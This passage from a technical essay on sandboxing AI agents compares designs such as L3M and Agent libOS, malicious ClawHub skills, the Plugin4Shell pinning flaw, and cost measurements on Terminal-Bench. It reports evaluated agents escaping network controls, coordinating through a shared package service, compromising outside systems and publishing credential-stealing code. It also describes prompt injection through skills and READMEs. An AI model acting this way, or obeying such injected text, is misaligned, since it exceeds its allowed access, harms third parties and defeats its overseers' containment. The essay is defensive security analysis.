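| Stage | Agent | Can read | Network | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of the packages that the project needs | Yes | A store of downloaded packages |
| Build | Builder | The source code and the packages | No | The finished program |
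| Run | Runner | The finished program | No | One new, empty folder |

The agent that started the builder and the runner passes the finished program to the runner and identifies it by its hash. If hostile text hijacks the builder, the builder can produce a harmful program, but the program doesn't run until the handover. If hostile text hijacks the runner, the runner can't change the program and can write only to the new folder. A stage that has read private source code never gets network access, and neither does any later stage. If the build turns out to need another package, it stops with an error.

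The builder can execute a project's code while compiling it. Build scripts run commands, compilers load plug-ins, and Lean can evaluate code while it compiles a file. A harmful project can therefore act during the build, before anyone approves the result. The build stage needs its own sandbox, regardless of who is allowed to run the finished program.

A hash guarantees that the runner gets the bytes the gate approved, but not that the approval was correct. If another model approves the handover after reading the same hostile documentation as the builder, its judgement may not be independent of the builder's. L3M also doesn't require the builder and runner to be separate. The owner has to arrange that through the agents' grants.

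### What L3M's designers have proved

L3M's designers have proved theorems about several of the checks in its code. Each theorem covers one check under stated conditions, and the designers say they have no proof for the whole system.

| Claim | Support | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path that leads out of the agent's directories | Proved | Covers the text of the path; a separate check at run time deals with symbolic links |
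| No agent can widen its own grant, and no child starts with more than its parent | Proved | Covers records that agents can write; a person may widen a grant later |
| The harness creates tokens only for authority in the grant | Proved | A check during the build, not a proof, prevents forged tokens |
| A sealed program directly uses only approved parts of Lean | Proved | Doesn't cover how Lean processes the program or how the approved parts behave |
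| The loading checks together confine a malicious program | Argued and tested | Not proved |
| The Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and six small files of C code work correctly | Trusted | A fault in any of them could break the protection |

The most important claim for self-made tools is that a malicious program can't get past the loading checks, and this is one of the claims without a proof. It depends on the Lean compiler, which is far larger than OpenSSH's monitor and processes code that a hijacked model may have written. By Anderson's criteria, L3M does well on checking every access, but its trusted base is not small. Reviewers can still use the proofs to identify which parts of the argument need the closest scrutiny.

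An agent in L3M can also work on L3M's own source code. The build fails if a change breaks a theorem, but not if the change rewrites the theorem to claim less. *L3M* therefore recommends that someone other than the agent making the changes hold the theorems and the tests, under a separate grant.

### Agent libOS: checking each call

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) starts from the same rule, that a self-evolving agent "may change what it can ask for" but not what it may affect. L3M checks a program's form before it runs, whereas Agent libOS accepts ordinary code and checks each action the code attempts.

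Its agents write tools in TypeScript, a common programming language, and run them under a program called Deno. A tool has only one way to reach the rest of the system, a function that sends a request to the harness. It can't import other code. The harness carries out a request only if all of these conditions hold:

- The process making the request is still active.
- The process has a privilege that covers this operation on this particular file, host or other resource.
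- The operation is within the limits that the owner set for the current task.
- A fixed policy or a person allows it.
- Enough of the budget for computing time, data and model calls remains.
- The request uses one of the system's defined operations.

A person's approval therefore can't make up for a missing privilege, so a tired user can do less damage than in a system where one click overrides everything. Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't bring back a privilege that the owner has since revoked. By contrast, the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted forged records in saved state when a user resumed a session.

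Agent libOS also labels data by how private and how trustworthy it is, and the labels stay with the data as it passes between tools and agents. Before any data leaves the system, the harness compares its labels with what the recipient may receive. A person can release one private item to one recipient, but that release can't make untrustworthy data count as trustworthy.

Zhang tested the full system and some simpler alternatives on 33 scripted tasks. The full system carried out 119 operations, none of them unauthorised, and refused nothing that it should have allowed. With a plain wrapper around the tools, 20 of 29 operations were unauthorised. With a confirmation step added to the wrapper, 20 of 64 were unauthorised. Removing the rule that a child agent can't have more authority than its parent let one unauthorised operation through.

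The alternatives were deliberately simple, and scripts chose the actions, so the results show that the checks work in the cases the author thought of, but not how the system would stand up to someone trying to break it. Agent libOS runs as a normal Python program, and Zhang warns that it is not a kernel sandbox and that nobody has proved its restrictions on TypeScript are complete. Owners who need stronger isolation should put the riskier parts in a container or virtual machine. L3M's restricted form of Lean gives more assurance before a program runs, but an agent using Agent libOS can write its tools in a language that many programmers know.

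### Letting a model review new tools

Most agents have neither L3M's type checker nor Agent libOS's single entry point, and many skills are plain instructions that no type checker could assess. Another model can read both code and instructions. Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each new tool for faults and then having a model check it again whenever the agent reuses it, but did not test this.

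In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an auditor that reviews tools written by their system, EVOLVE. The tools are small programs that judge whether an agent's actions are safe, and EVOLVE keeps them for later use. Before review, an average of more than 20% of these safety tools had vulnerabilities. The auditor reduced the share of vulnerable tools from 44.78% to 8.20% in programming tasks with DeepSeek as the model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% in finance tasks with GPT-4o.

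A model also decided which tools counted as vulnerable, using ten common categories of software weakness. If that model and the auditor tend to miss the same faults, the real share of vulnerable tools after review is higher than reported. Even one vulnerable tool in twelve is a lot for an agent that writes tools every day.

Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a reviewer for skills. When the agent writes a skill, one model gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. A second model may delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. The harness later prefers skills that are useful and low in risk, and retires those that have led to harm. The researchers compared SafeEvolve with other measures on OpenClaw, using two methods of writing skills.

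| Measure | Saved skills that were unsafe | New-session tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | New-session tasks that led to harm | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same controls, but judging only usefulness | 26.1% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| A rule-based security plug-in from Adversa AI | 22.5% | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
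| SafeEvolve with extra protection for useful steps | 19.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but only narrowly. In the new session, it had six harmful outcomes in 150 tasks (4.0%), while the plug-in had seven in 150 (4.7%). The agent with the plug-in also completed many more tasks. However, SafeEvolve was much better at keeping unsafe skills out of later tasks, which might matter more with a model that follows its skills more faithfully.

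Nearly a fifth of the skills saved under SafeEvolve were still unsafe. One reason is that the basic version revises skills but, unlike a monitor, doesn't refuse them. If the second model can't rewrite a skill to lower its risk score, the original goes into the library with the review attached.

A person could review each tool instead, as in OpenClaw's earlier design. L3M uses human review for its most trusted text. An agent can rewrite its own copy of the instructions for its role, but only a person can publish a new version for other agents. This probably works because publishing is rare. If an agent wrote several tools a day, reviewing each one would bring back the problem of users approving nearly everything.

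### Harm within the author's authority

Limiting a tool to its author's authority limits the damage it can do, but much can still go wrong within that authority. The limit helps with the archive tool in Shao and colleagues' tests. In L3M, a program that followed a file name out of the agent's directories would fail, because its token doesn't cover anything there. It could still overwrite the wrong file inside those directories.

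The limit doesn't help at all with another of their examples. An agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool reads and writes files in both cases, so its footprint and tokens would be the same, and every check in L3M would pass. Someone has to notice that medical records need a different list.

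Even a program that only reads files can mislead the agent, because the model reads what the program returns. If hostile text influenced the agent while it was writing the TODO counter, the counter could leave out some comments or return false instructions along with the total. L3M marks tool output as untrusted, but its designers don't claim that this stops a model from following instructions in it.

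A program whose footprint includes both files and the network can also send project files to any host named in the network token. L3M doesn't review either kind of access, because the owner approved the limits when writing the grant. *L3M* acknowledges that the system accepts a grant that gives one agent access to both private source code and every host on the internet. Zhang likewise says that prompt injection can still cause any harm that the task's policy permits.

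L3M can undo some of this damage. Before a file tool changes a file, the harness saves the old contents so that the owner can later restore the agent's files to an earlier state. But Git eventually discards the saved copies, and it may do so before anyone notices that a tool has been damaging records. Restoring files also can't recall anything that has already left the machine.

A saved program's limit also changes with the agent's grant, because L3M gives the program the tokens that the agent has when the program runs, not those it had when it wrote the program. If an agent without network access saves a program that lists the network in its footprint, the harness won't offer that program to the model. But if the owner later adds network access for an unrelated task, the program becomes available the next time the agent starts, and nothing requires anyone to look at it again. A parent agent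 can also read its children's programs, and if it copied one, the program would run with the parent's wider access.

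## Installing tools written by others

Most programs on a Unix machine come from strangers, usually through a package manager, which downloads, installs and updates them. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has one called apt. Debian signs an index that lists a hash of each package, so apt can check whether somebody has altered a package since Debian published it.

Apt needs root to write to the system's directories, but it also has to parse whatever a web server sends. In 2014 its developers separated the two jobs by making the helper programs that download files, decompress them and check signatures switch to an unprivileged account, _apt, shortly after they start (*APT 1.1~exp3 released to experimental*, 2014). Klode (2017) explained in *Warning messages about unsandboxed downloads* that this protects people from bugs in the code for web connections, encryption and compression.

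The separation has been hard to maintain. At first, apt downloaded nothing if a helper could not give up root. Later versions printed a warning and downloaded the file as root, for example when _apt could not access the chosen folder. Klode hoped that apt would eventually open the file itself and pass the descriptor to the helper, as OpenSSH's monitor does with a terminal. The developers also considered filtering the helpers' system calls, but they turned the filter off by default in April 2018, according to Debian's *stable NEWS*.

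### The right to install and the right to run

A Debian package can contain scripts that run during installation, normally as root and often for good reason. For example, apt's own installation script, quoted in the bug report *Can't drop privileges for downloading*, creates the _apt account, and only root can create accounts.

In *Warning messages about unsandboxed downloads*, a user listed the six processes involved in one installation. Only the process that handled the web connection ran as _apt. The other five, including the package's script, ran as root, and the user doubted that the arrangement was much safer. The split still helps, because the _apt process was the one exposed to the network. But the user was right to worry about the script. Nothing limits what a harmful script can do, and a valid signature shows only who published it.

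On Debian, the right to install programs gives a user much more power than the right to run them. Someone who can install any package can run any code as root, so administrators usually keep the right to install for themselves. Once a program is installed, any user can start it, and the kernel gives it only that user's privileges unless it is a setuid program.

For an agent, the two rights are nearly the same. Agents increasingly get new tools as plugins. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard, published in August, that puts skills and tool servers into one installable package. Installing a plugin for one user generally doesn't require root. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code's plugins run without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. A skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server,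 though the user has agreed only to the installation.

When installing something on Unix requires root, administrators have a chance to check it first. An agent can pass that point unnoticed, and it may also choose what to install. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) recounts a case that the security company Mandiant reported in September. An attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. After someone installed it, the attacker stole access tokens and released a worm that spread to about 100 of the company's repositories. Trent also describes attackers who register package names that models have invented and wait for an agent to install them. A signature doesn't help here, because the attacker is the package's real publisher.

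### Why a skill resists a permission list

Pirch and colleagues want skills to declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do. The user would approve a skill's list, and the harness would check every tool call against it. A weather skill would then have no access to private email, and a text-summarising skill could not send network requests without permission.

But a skill is often just text, which the model can turn into different tool calls each time, so a reviewer has no code to compare with the list. Suppose a skill explains how to prepare monthly figures for an accountant. One user's agent might read a single spreadsheet, while another's might search a mailbox for invoices, run a script to convert them and email the result. A list that covers the second case gives the first agent far more access than it needs, but a shorter list makes the skill fail for the second user.

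The harness also has to identify which skill each tool call comes from. Android can identify the app behind a request because each app normally runs under its own user ID. But when a model has read three skills and a web page, its next tool call doesn't show which of them led to it. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context with its own narrow permissions, so the harness could determine which permissions to apply. None of the four agents they studied does this.

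A skill may also bring its own programs, and a malicious skill might replace a program that the harness trusts. The tool's name would still be on the list, but different code would run. Pirch and colleagues therefore want the harness to prevent changes to registered tools and to record where each one came from.

The Agent Skills specification, a common format for skills, has an experimental field for allowed tools, and support for it may vary between agents. Willison found the specification "quite heavily under-specified". The example he quotes from it lists Git commands, a data-processing program and reading files. If an agent treated this list as permission already given rather than a limit, the skill's author would decide what the skill may do. Part of the example also matches commands by their text, which is a weak way to restrict them.

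### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported that the company had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics. Some skills were carelessly written, for example with passwords written into the code. Others were deliberate attacks, including all 314 that VirusTotal analysed from one publisher.

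One of that publisher's skills claimed to provide financial data. No antivirus engine flagged it, and the package contained almost no code. Its instructions required the user to download and run a program from somewhere else. On a Mac, that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would find none in the package.

Another audit, from the day before, shows how much a few people can affect such counts. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, but 335 of them belonged to one campaign. Without it, 6 of 2,522 skills were malicious, or about 0.2%. Trent cites a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, also about 0.2%, with more than half of those from one attacker. These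 figures exclude any malicious skills the researchers missed.

Even if only a small percentage of skills are malicious, a popular malicious skill can affect many agents. In AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a security company says it built a malicious skill as a test and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Agents often follow a malicious skill once they have it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a study that tested two coding agents on 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

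The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February. OpenClaw hashes each published skill and checks for an earlier verdict. If there is none, a language model reads the whole package, including the instructions. ClawHub approves skills the model considers harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans would miss some harmful instructions written in ordinary language, and told users that a clean result does not mean a skill is safe.

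Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing programs on Macs, using much the same deception as the February campaign. A third contained a file so large that scanners did not process it. Another company had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The other two were financial schemes. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

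One of the financial skills, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokers. Each time the agent used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. By editing the list, the publisher could change the advice on every machine that had the skill without changing the skill's files, so a daily scan of the package would have found no difference.

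### Pins that four agents did not check

Even a harmless skill can become dangerous if somebody takes over its repository. AIR describes the hijacking of 925 skills this way, affecting 134,000 agents. The usual protection is pinning, in which a reviewer approves one version of a plugin, the marketplace records its hash, and the agent should install only code that matches that hash.

On 17 September 2026, the company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, its name for a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These tools did not check that the plugin code they had installed was the pinned version. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code and still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed, harmless plugin without any action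 by the user.

The fix is short. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) says the agent must check the code it has just fetched against the pin and stop if they don't match. Jing's executor does something similar when it checks an approved file's hash just before running the file.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages in late September, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026) gives the release date for Codex.

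| Agent | Repair |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, released on 29 July |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

AIR had told all four vendors about the flaw in June. Anthropic's release notes did not mention the fix, so users who relied on them to decide whether to update had no reason to hurry. The omission may have protected users of the other agents for a while. But by 18 September, after the disclosure, no vendor had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, so an administrator who relied on advisories or CVE listings would have missed it.

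The flaw is a straightforward failure of complete mediation. The agents relied on the reviewer's decision about particular bytes without confirming that they had those bytes. A marketplace can reduce the risk by limiting which sites its plugins come from, but only the agent can make this check. AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says was not affected.

### Approval that lapses

A verified pin works for code on the user's machine, but many tools run on somebody else's server, where the user can't see the code or stop the operator from changing it. Anthropic warns that a hosted tool server or cloud connector can change its behaviour at any time after approval, so the user's original decision may no longer apply.

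The harness could detect some changes by comparing the server's tool descriptions with the ones the user approved, and ask the user to approve them again if they differ. But a server can keep the same description and change what the tool does, for example so that it also sends a copy of each document to another company. The harness would not detect this, because it sends the same request as before and gets a normal answer.

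Local settings for a tool server, such as those involved in the Cursor flaw that Canyon Road lists, are easier to protect because they are in a file, where an agent can detect a change and require new approval.

Auditing the connector also doesn't cover the data it fetches. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes every malware check and works correctly, but it loads a README file (a project's introductory page) that contains hostile instructions. Pinning the connector's version, verifying its signature and reading its source code guard against harmful code, but not against prompt injection.

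Anthropic recommends examining tool results as strictly as web pages before the model reads them. This adds delay and misses some attacks, but the company prefers it to investigating afterwards, because if a poisoned result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Changes by anyone without the publisher's key | A malicious publisher, a stolen key or the wrong choice of package |
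| Pinning, with a check of the installed code | Changes to the code after review | Faults in the reviewed version, data fetched later and changes on a remote server |
| Declared permissions, enforced by the harness | Access to anything the tool did not declare | Harm within the declared permissions |
| A curated directory | Tools that reviewers or scanners recognise as harmful | Disguised tools, changes between reviews and tools from elsewhere |
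| A trial on fake data | Exposure of real data during the trial | Behaviour that appears later or only with real data |

The money-radar skill would probably have passed most of these checks. Its publisher could have signed it, and pinning its version would have preserved the same harmful instructions. A list of permissions would have included access to the publisher's website, which seems reasonable for a skill that compares financial products. A trial would have produced plausible advice. Reading the instructions offered the best chance of catching it, because they openly told the agent to use the referral links. Unit 42 recommends auditing each skill line by line and comparing its network traffic with its documentation, but few users will do this for every skill they install.

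The operator of a curated directory can review a tool once for many users. Anthropic continuously reviews the connectors in its directory and advises treating everything else as untrusted. Companies can also restrict where tools come from. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting that forces Copilot's skills, hooks and tool servers to come through plugins. This restores some of the Unix distinction between installing and running, since an administrator can control the plugins while employees and their agents use them. The setting helps only if somebody reviews the plugins well.

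Pinning also delays repairs. Until a reviewer approves a new version and changes the pin, every user keeps the old version with its known faults. Automatic updates avoid this delay, but they give the publisher continuing control over what runs on the user's machine. Debian's users accept the same risk whenever they install an update, and the update's installation script can run as root.

Anthropic suggests first running tools from outside its directory with fake data in a contained environment. Trent describes an incident from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations in which isolation failed and Claude Mythos 5, believing it was still in a simulation, published a package with credential-stealing code on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, from which it stole credentials. A machine that tests strangers' code should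 therefore have no real credentials.

Limits on which files and network addresses a tool can reach are the most dependable of these remedies, because they still apply after a publisher changes the tool or a reviewer makes a mistake. The harness can enforce them on a program's process, but for a skill that consists only of text, they have to apply to the whole agent while it follows the skill. These limits can keep a financial advice tool from reading the user's passwords, though they can't ensure that its advice is honest.

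Controls on installation are less reliable for an agent that also makes its own tools. An agent that isn't allowed to install a skill from a marketplace could still read the skill's instructions on a web page and save the same procedure as its own.

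## Testing the separation and counting its cost

One judges a separation by assuming that an attacker has complete control of the worker, however they gained it, and working out what the attacker can reach from there. Provos and colleagues did this for OpenSSH.

For an agent, the model takes the worker's place. *L3M* assumes that the model already does whatever hostile text tells it to. It lists nine things a hijacked model might try, such as rewriting another agent's records, and names the check that stops each one. It also lists harm that the checks don't prevent. An agent that can read a secret key and push files to a shared repository can push the key. If the owner sets no limit on model calls, only the provider's bill limits what the agent spends.

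An owner can also run the test in practice. Li and colleagues did so with scripts in place of the model, but a script can only do what its author thought of. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models to let the model look for weaknesses. The model studies the sandbox's configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm that the real task is solvable, because agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible.

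A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that the separation holds. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a hundred failures, the rate could still be 3%, or 30 escapes in a thousand runs. Anthropic similarly recommends testing at length because some evaluations run thousands of times.

### Whether the kernel holds

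Provos and colleagues assumed that the kernel was sound. The kernel enforces the restrictions imposed by the worker's empty directory and unused user ID, so a worker that can exploit a kernel flaw may escape both.

Suppose an attacker has a chance *m* of finding a usable flaw in the monitor, *w* of finding one in the worker, and *k* of finding one in the kernel that a captured worker can use. If these chances are small and independent, the attacker's chance of becoming root is about *m* + *wk*. Without the split, it would be about *m* + *w*. A sound kernel makes *k* zero, but the split is still worthwhile as long as *k* is well below one.

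An agent with a shell has less protection than OpenSSH's worker. An attacker needs a bug to run code in the worker, but a hijacked agent can already run code as part of its job. So once a prompt injection succeeds, *w* is effectively one and does not reduce *k*. An agent that compiles and tests programs also needs many more system calls than the worker, which exposes more of the kernel.

Models have probably made *k* larger, because they now find many flaws. OpenSSH's developers received many AI-assisted reports in 2026, and OpenClaw's project published 602 advisories in three and a half months. Neither example covers the Linux kernel, but the kernel is far larger than either program and also has to handle requests from code that may be hostile. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that containers don't confine agents, because containers share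 the host's kernel and the kernel has vulnerabilities. It adds that user namespaces, a Linux feature meant to reduce the risk, may increase it.

The usual answer is a virtual machine, which gives the agent its own kernel. In July, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get Claude Cowork out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The agent reached the host, where it could have taken keys and cloud credentials. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, but SC Media UK described people who still ran Cowork locally as exposed.

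The escape was a deliberate demonstration, and the flawed kernel belonged to the virtual machine. According to Anthropic, four of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms depend on that kernel. A virtual machine adds a boundary, but some of the agent's isolation may still depend on a kernel the agent can attack.

After testing GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security company Trail of Bits concluded more generally in August that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface" to contain an agent with strong hacking skills (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Even running with a display adds code that the agent can attack. An ordinary office agent that has read a hostile email is less able to break out, especially if its safeguards are on. The value of *k* therefore depends on the model as well as the kernel, and an owner who installs a better model may weaken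 the sandbox without changing it.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

In mid-2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents under evaluation had acted on systems outside their tests.

The most serious case involved OpenAI's models. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, they got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach of its controls to a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages to the test environments, and says that customer data was unaffected.

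Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler cause. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left internet access open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One case involved the malicious PyPI package described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, with the same partner and kind of misconfiguration.

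The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported its own incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Only OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary. Anthropic's partner had left one open, and the British test allowed internet access without an effective limit on what the model did with it. A perfect kernel would not have prevented either case. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment, a single layer of defence. All the models also ran with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities. Both companies say their normal safeguards would have caught or blocked such behaviour.

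OpenAI's case is more informative about separation in depth. On 9 July an agent gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got past these controls through the package service, which they had to allow. Cowork's filter had the same weakness when it approved an address without limiting what the agent could do there.

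OpenAI had already found that agents had taken over this service. On 5 and 6 July it blocked the parts it knew to be vulnerable. It resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and agents began using a different flaw the next day. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On a machine with such a flaw, the kernel can't be assumed sound even if the agent is unable to discover new flaws.

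Reviewing old records can also test a separation, but it can miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. That review missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

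### Green's argument about worms

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote his essay to try to judge other people's arguments about containment. His argument about worms doesn't depend on any agent breaking out of its own sandbox.

OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but many could use the same package service, and they began leaving messages there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other sent more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 took part in the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*.

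In a passage Willison quotes, Green describes this as "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. The agents left instructions for each other in the shared service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents belonging to different people could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents, while each stays inside its sandbox and uses only channels its owner allows.

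Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will spread prompt injections that copy themselves, although nobody had yet seen one in the wild.

A defender of sandboxes can reply that OpenAI's agents weren't properly separated from each other. Many test environments shared credentials for a service that agents could write to. OpenSSH's workers also share a user ID, but the kernel keeps a captured worker from interfering with the others. OpenAI could have given each agent its own credentials and a read-only package store. The company removed the shared credentials from new runs in early July, after agents had been exchanging messages for weeks.

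This repair doesn't work for email, because an email agent has to read messages from other people and often has to send them too. But a worm also needs each agent to treat the text in a message as an instruction and to have permission to send it on, and a designer can remove either condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed the first for teams of agents by making their interpreter reject any instruction that contained text from a tool. An owner can remove the second by limiting who the agent may write to. CoSAI, a coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, makes the same distinction in general terms between a sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and limits on the agent's authority, which determine what it may do there.

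In Anthropic's products, standard isolation software held and only the custom parts failed, which also favours containment. Agents still read files, open network connections and start processes, so mature tools for limiting these actions still apply. In its August review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox software to reach something it wasn't supposed to. Models had used various misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system.

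This part of the reply is weaker now than when Anthropic first made it in May. The Cowork demonstration and Trail of Bits' tests came later, and the service that failed at OpenAI was a third-party product, which weakens the idea that only custom parts are weak. The point about authority is stronger. Green shows convincingly that putting each agent in its own sandbox is not enough. His example is also a reason to extend the separation to the channels between agents.

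The test at the start of this section should be extended in the same way. If several agents can write to a place the others read, an owner should assume an attacker controls all of them. An agent that can read customer records but has no network access looks safe on its own, as does one that can send email but can't read the records. If both can use the same notes folder, they can together email the records out.

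### What the limits cost on Terminal-Bench

L3M's designers measured how much work an agent can still do under tight limits. They used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a container and an instruction and checks the result with the task's tests. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 with the same reasoning effort, a 75-minute limit and three attempts at each task. The last three columns of the table are averages over successful attempts only.

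| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with only undoable or bounded tools | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| The same, without self-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
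| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disputes rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |

"Undoable" means that the harness can restore what was there before, and "bounded" means that a capability token limited the tool's reach in advance.

The 32.5-point gap between Claude Code and the most useful restricted version of L3M reflects more than the effect of containment, since more than half of it remains when L3M has a shell and no review. Nobody had tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or handling of context, whereas Claude Code is a commercial product. With a shell, L3M used 74% more tokens than Claude Code for almost the same number of model calls, a difference the designers attribute to the harness.

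Containment may explain some of the remaining gap, because L3M's sandboxed shell can't reach the network and Claude Code's shell could. The choice of tasks may also have favoured Claude Code, since the designers picked ones that it had finished in a median time of an hour or less in a public run.

The comparison within *L3M* is more informative. *L3M* reports that the restricted tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. The result is less favourable by individual attempts, where successes fell from 34 with the shell to 18 with the restricted tools, a little over half as many. The agent still solved some tasks, but less reliably.

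With only 37 tasks, a success rate around 40% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, although comparisons between configurations are somewhat more reliable because all of them were given the same tasks. The reported figure of 41.7% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 37. It would match 15 out of 36, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. All the results come from one model, and a stronger one might find more ways to work without a shell or make better use of one.

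The benefit of self-written programs is especially uncertain. The difference between 27.0% and 24.3% is one task. Five of the 18 successful attempts with restricted tools used such programs, but the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. The designers did nothing to encourage their use, and an agent has little chance to reuse what it has written when the tasks are separate. An owner whose agent does similar work every week might benefit more, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

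### Review by a second model

L3M can keep the shell and have another model review each command. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests, has no tools. It reads the command and the agent's reason for running it, decides whether the command is safe, and may suggest a safer way to do the same job. The agent can then keep its request, switch to the alternative or withdraw the request. If it keeps a command that the reviewer rejected, it must defend it, and the reviewer decides again. If they still disagree, a person decides, unless the owner has chosen in advance to approve or reject all such commands.

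Review made no clear difference to success. The two versions with review solved 40.5% and 43.2% of tasks, a difference of one task. *L3M* reports that review added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt, and a median delay of 8.6 seconds per reviewed command. The increases in the table are somewhat larger because they cover only successful attempts. Spending rises less than token use because the reviewer is a cheaper model than the agent.

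About 90% of the commands were eventually judged safe. For another 6%, the agent used a safer tool instead, and it withdrew 2%. Only 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. Judging from the extra model calls, a successful attempt includes roughly 20 reviewed commands, so a person would have to decide about once every two successful attempts. This is a large improvement on a prompt for every command, and people may pay more attention to a question that comes up so rarely.

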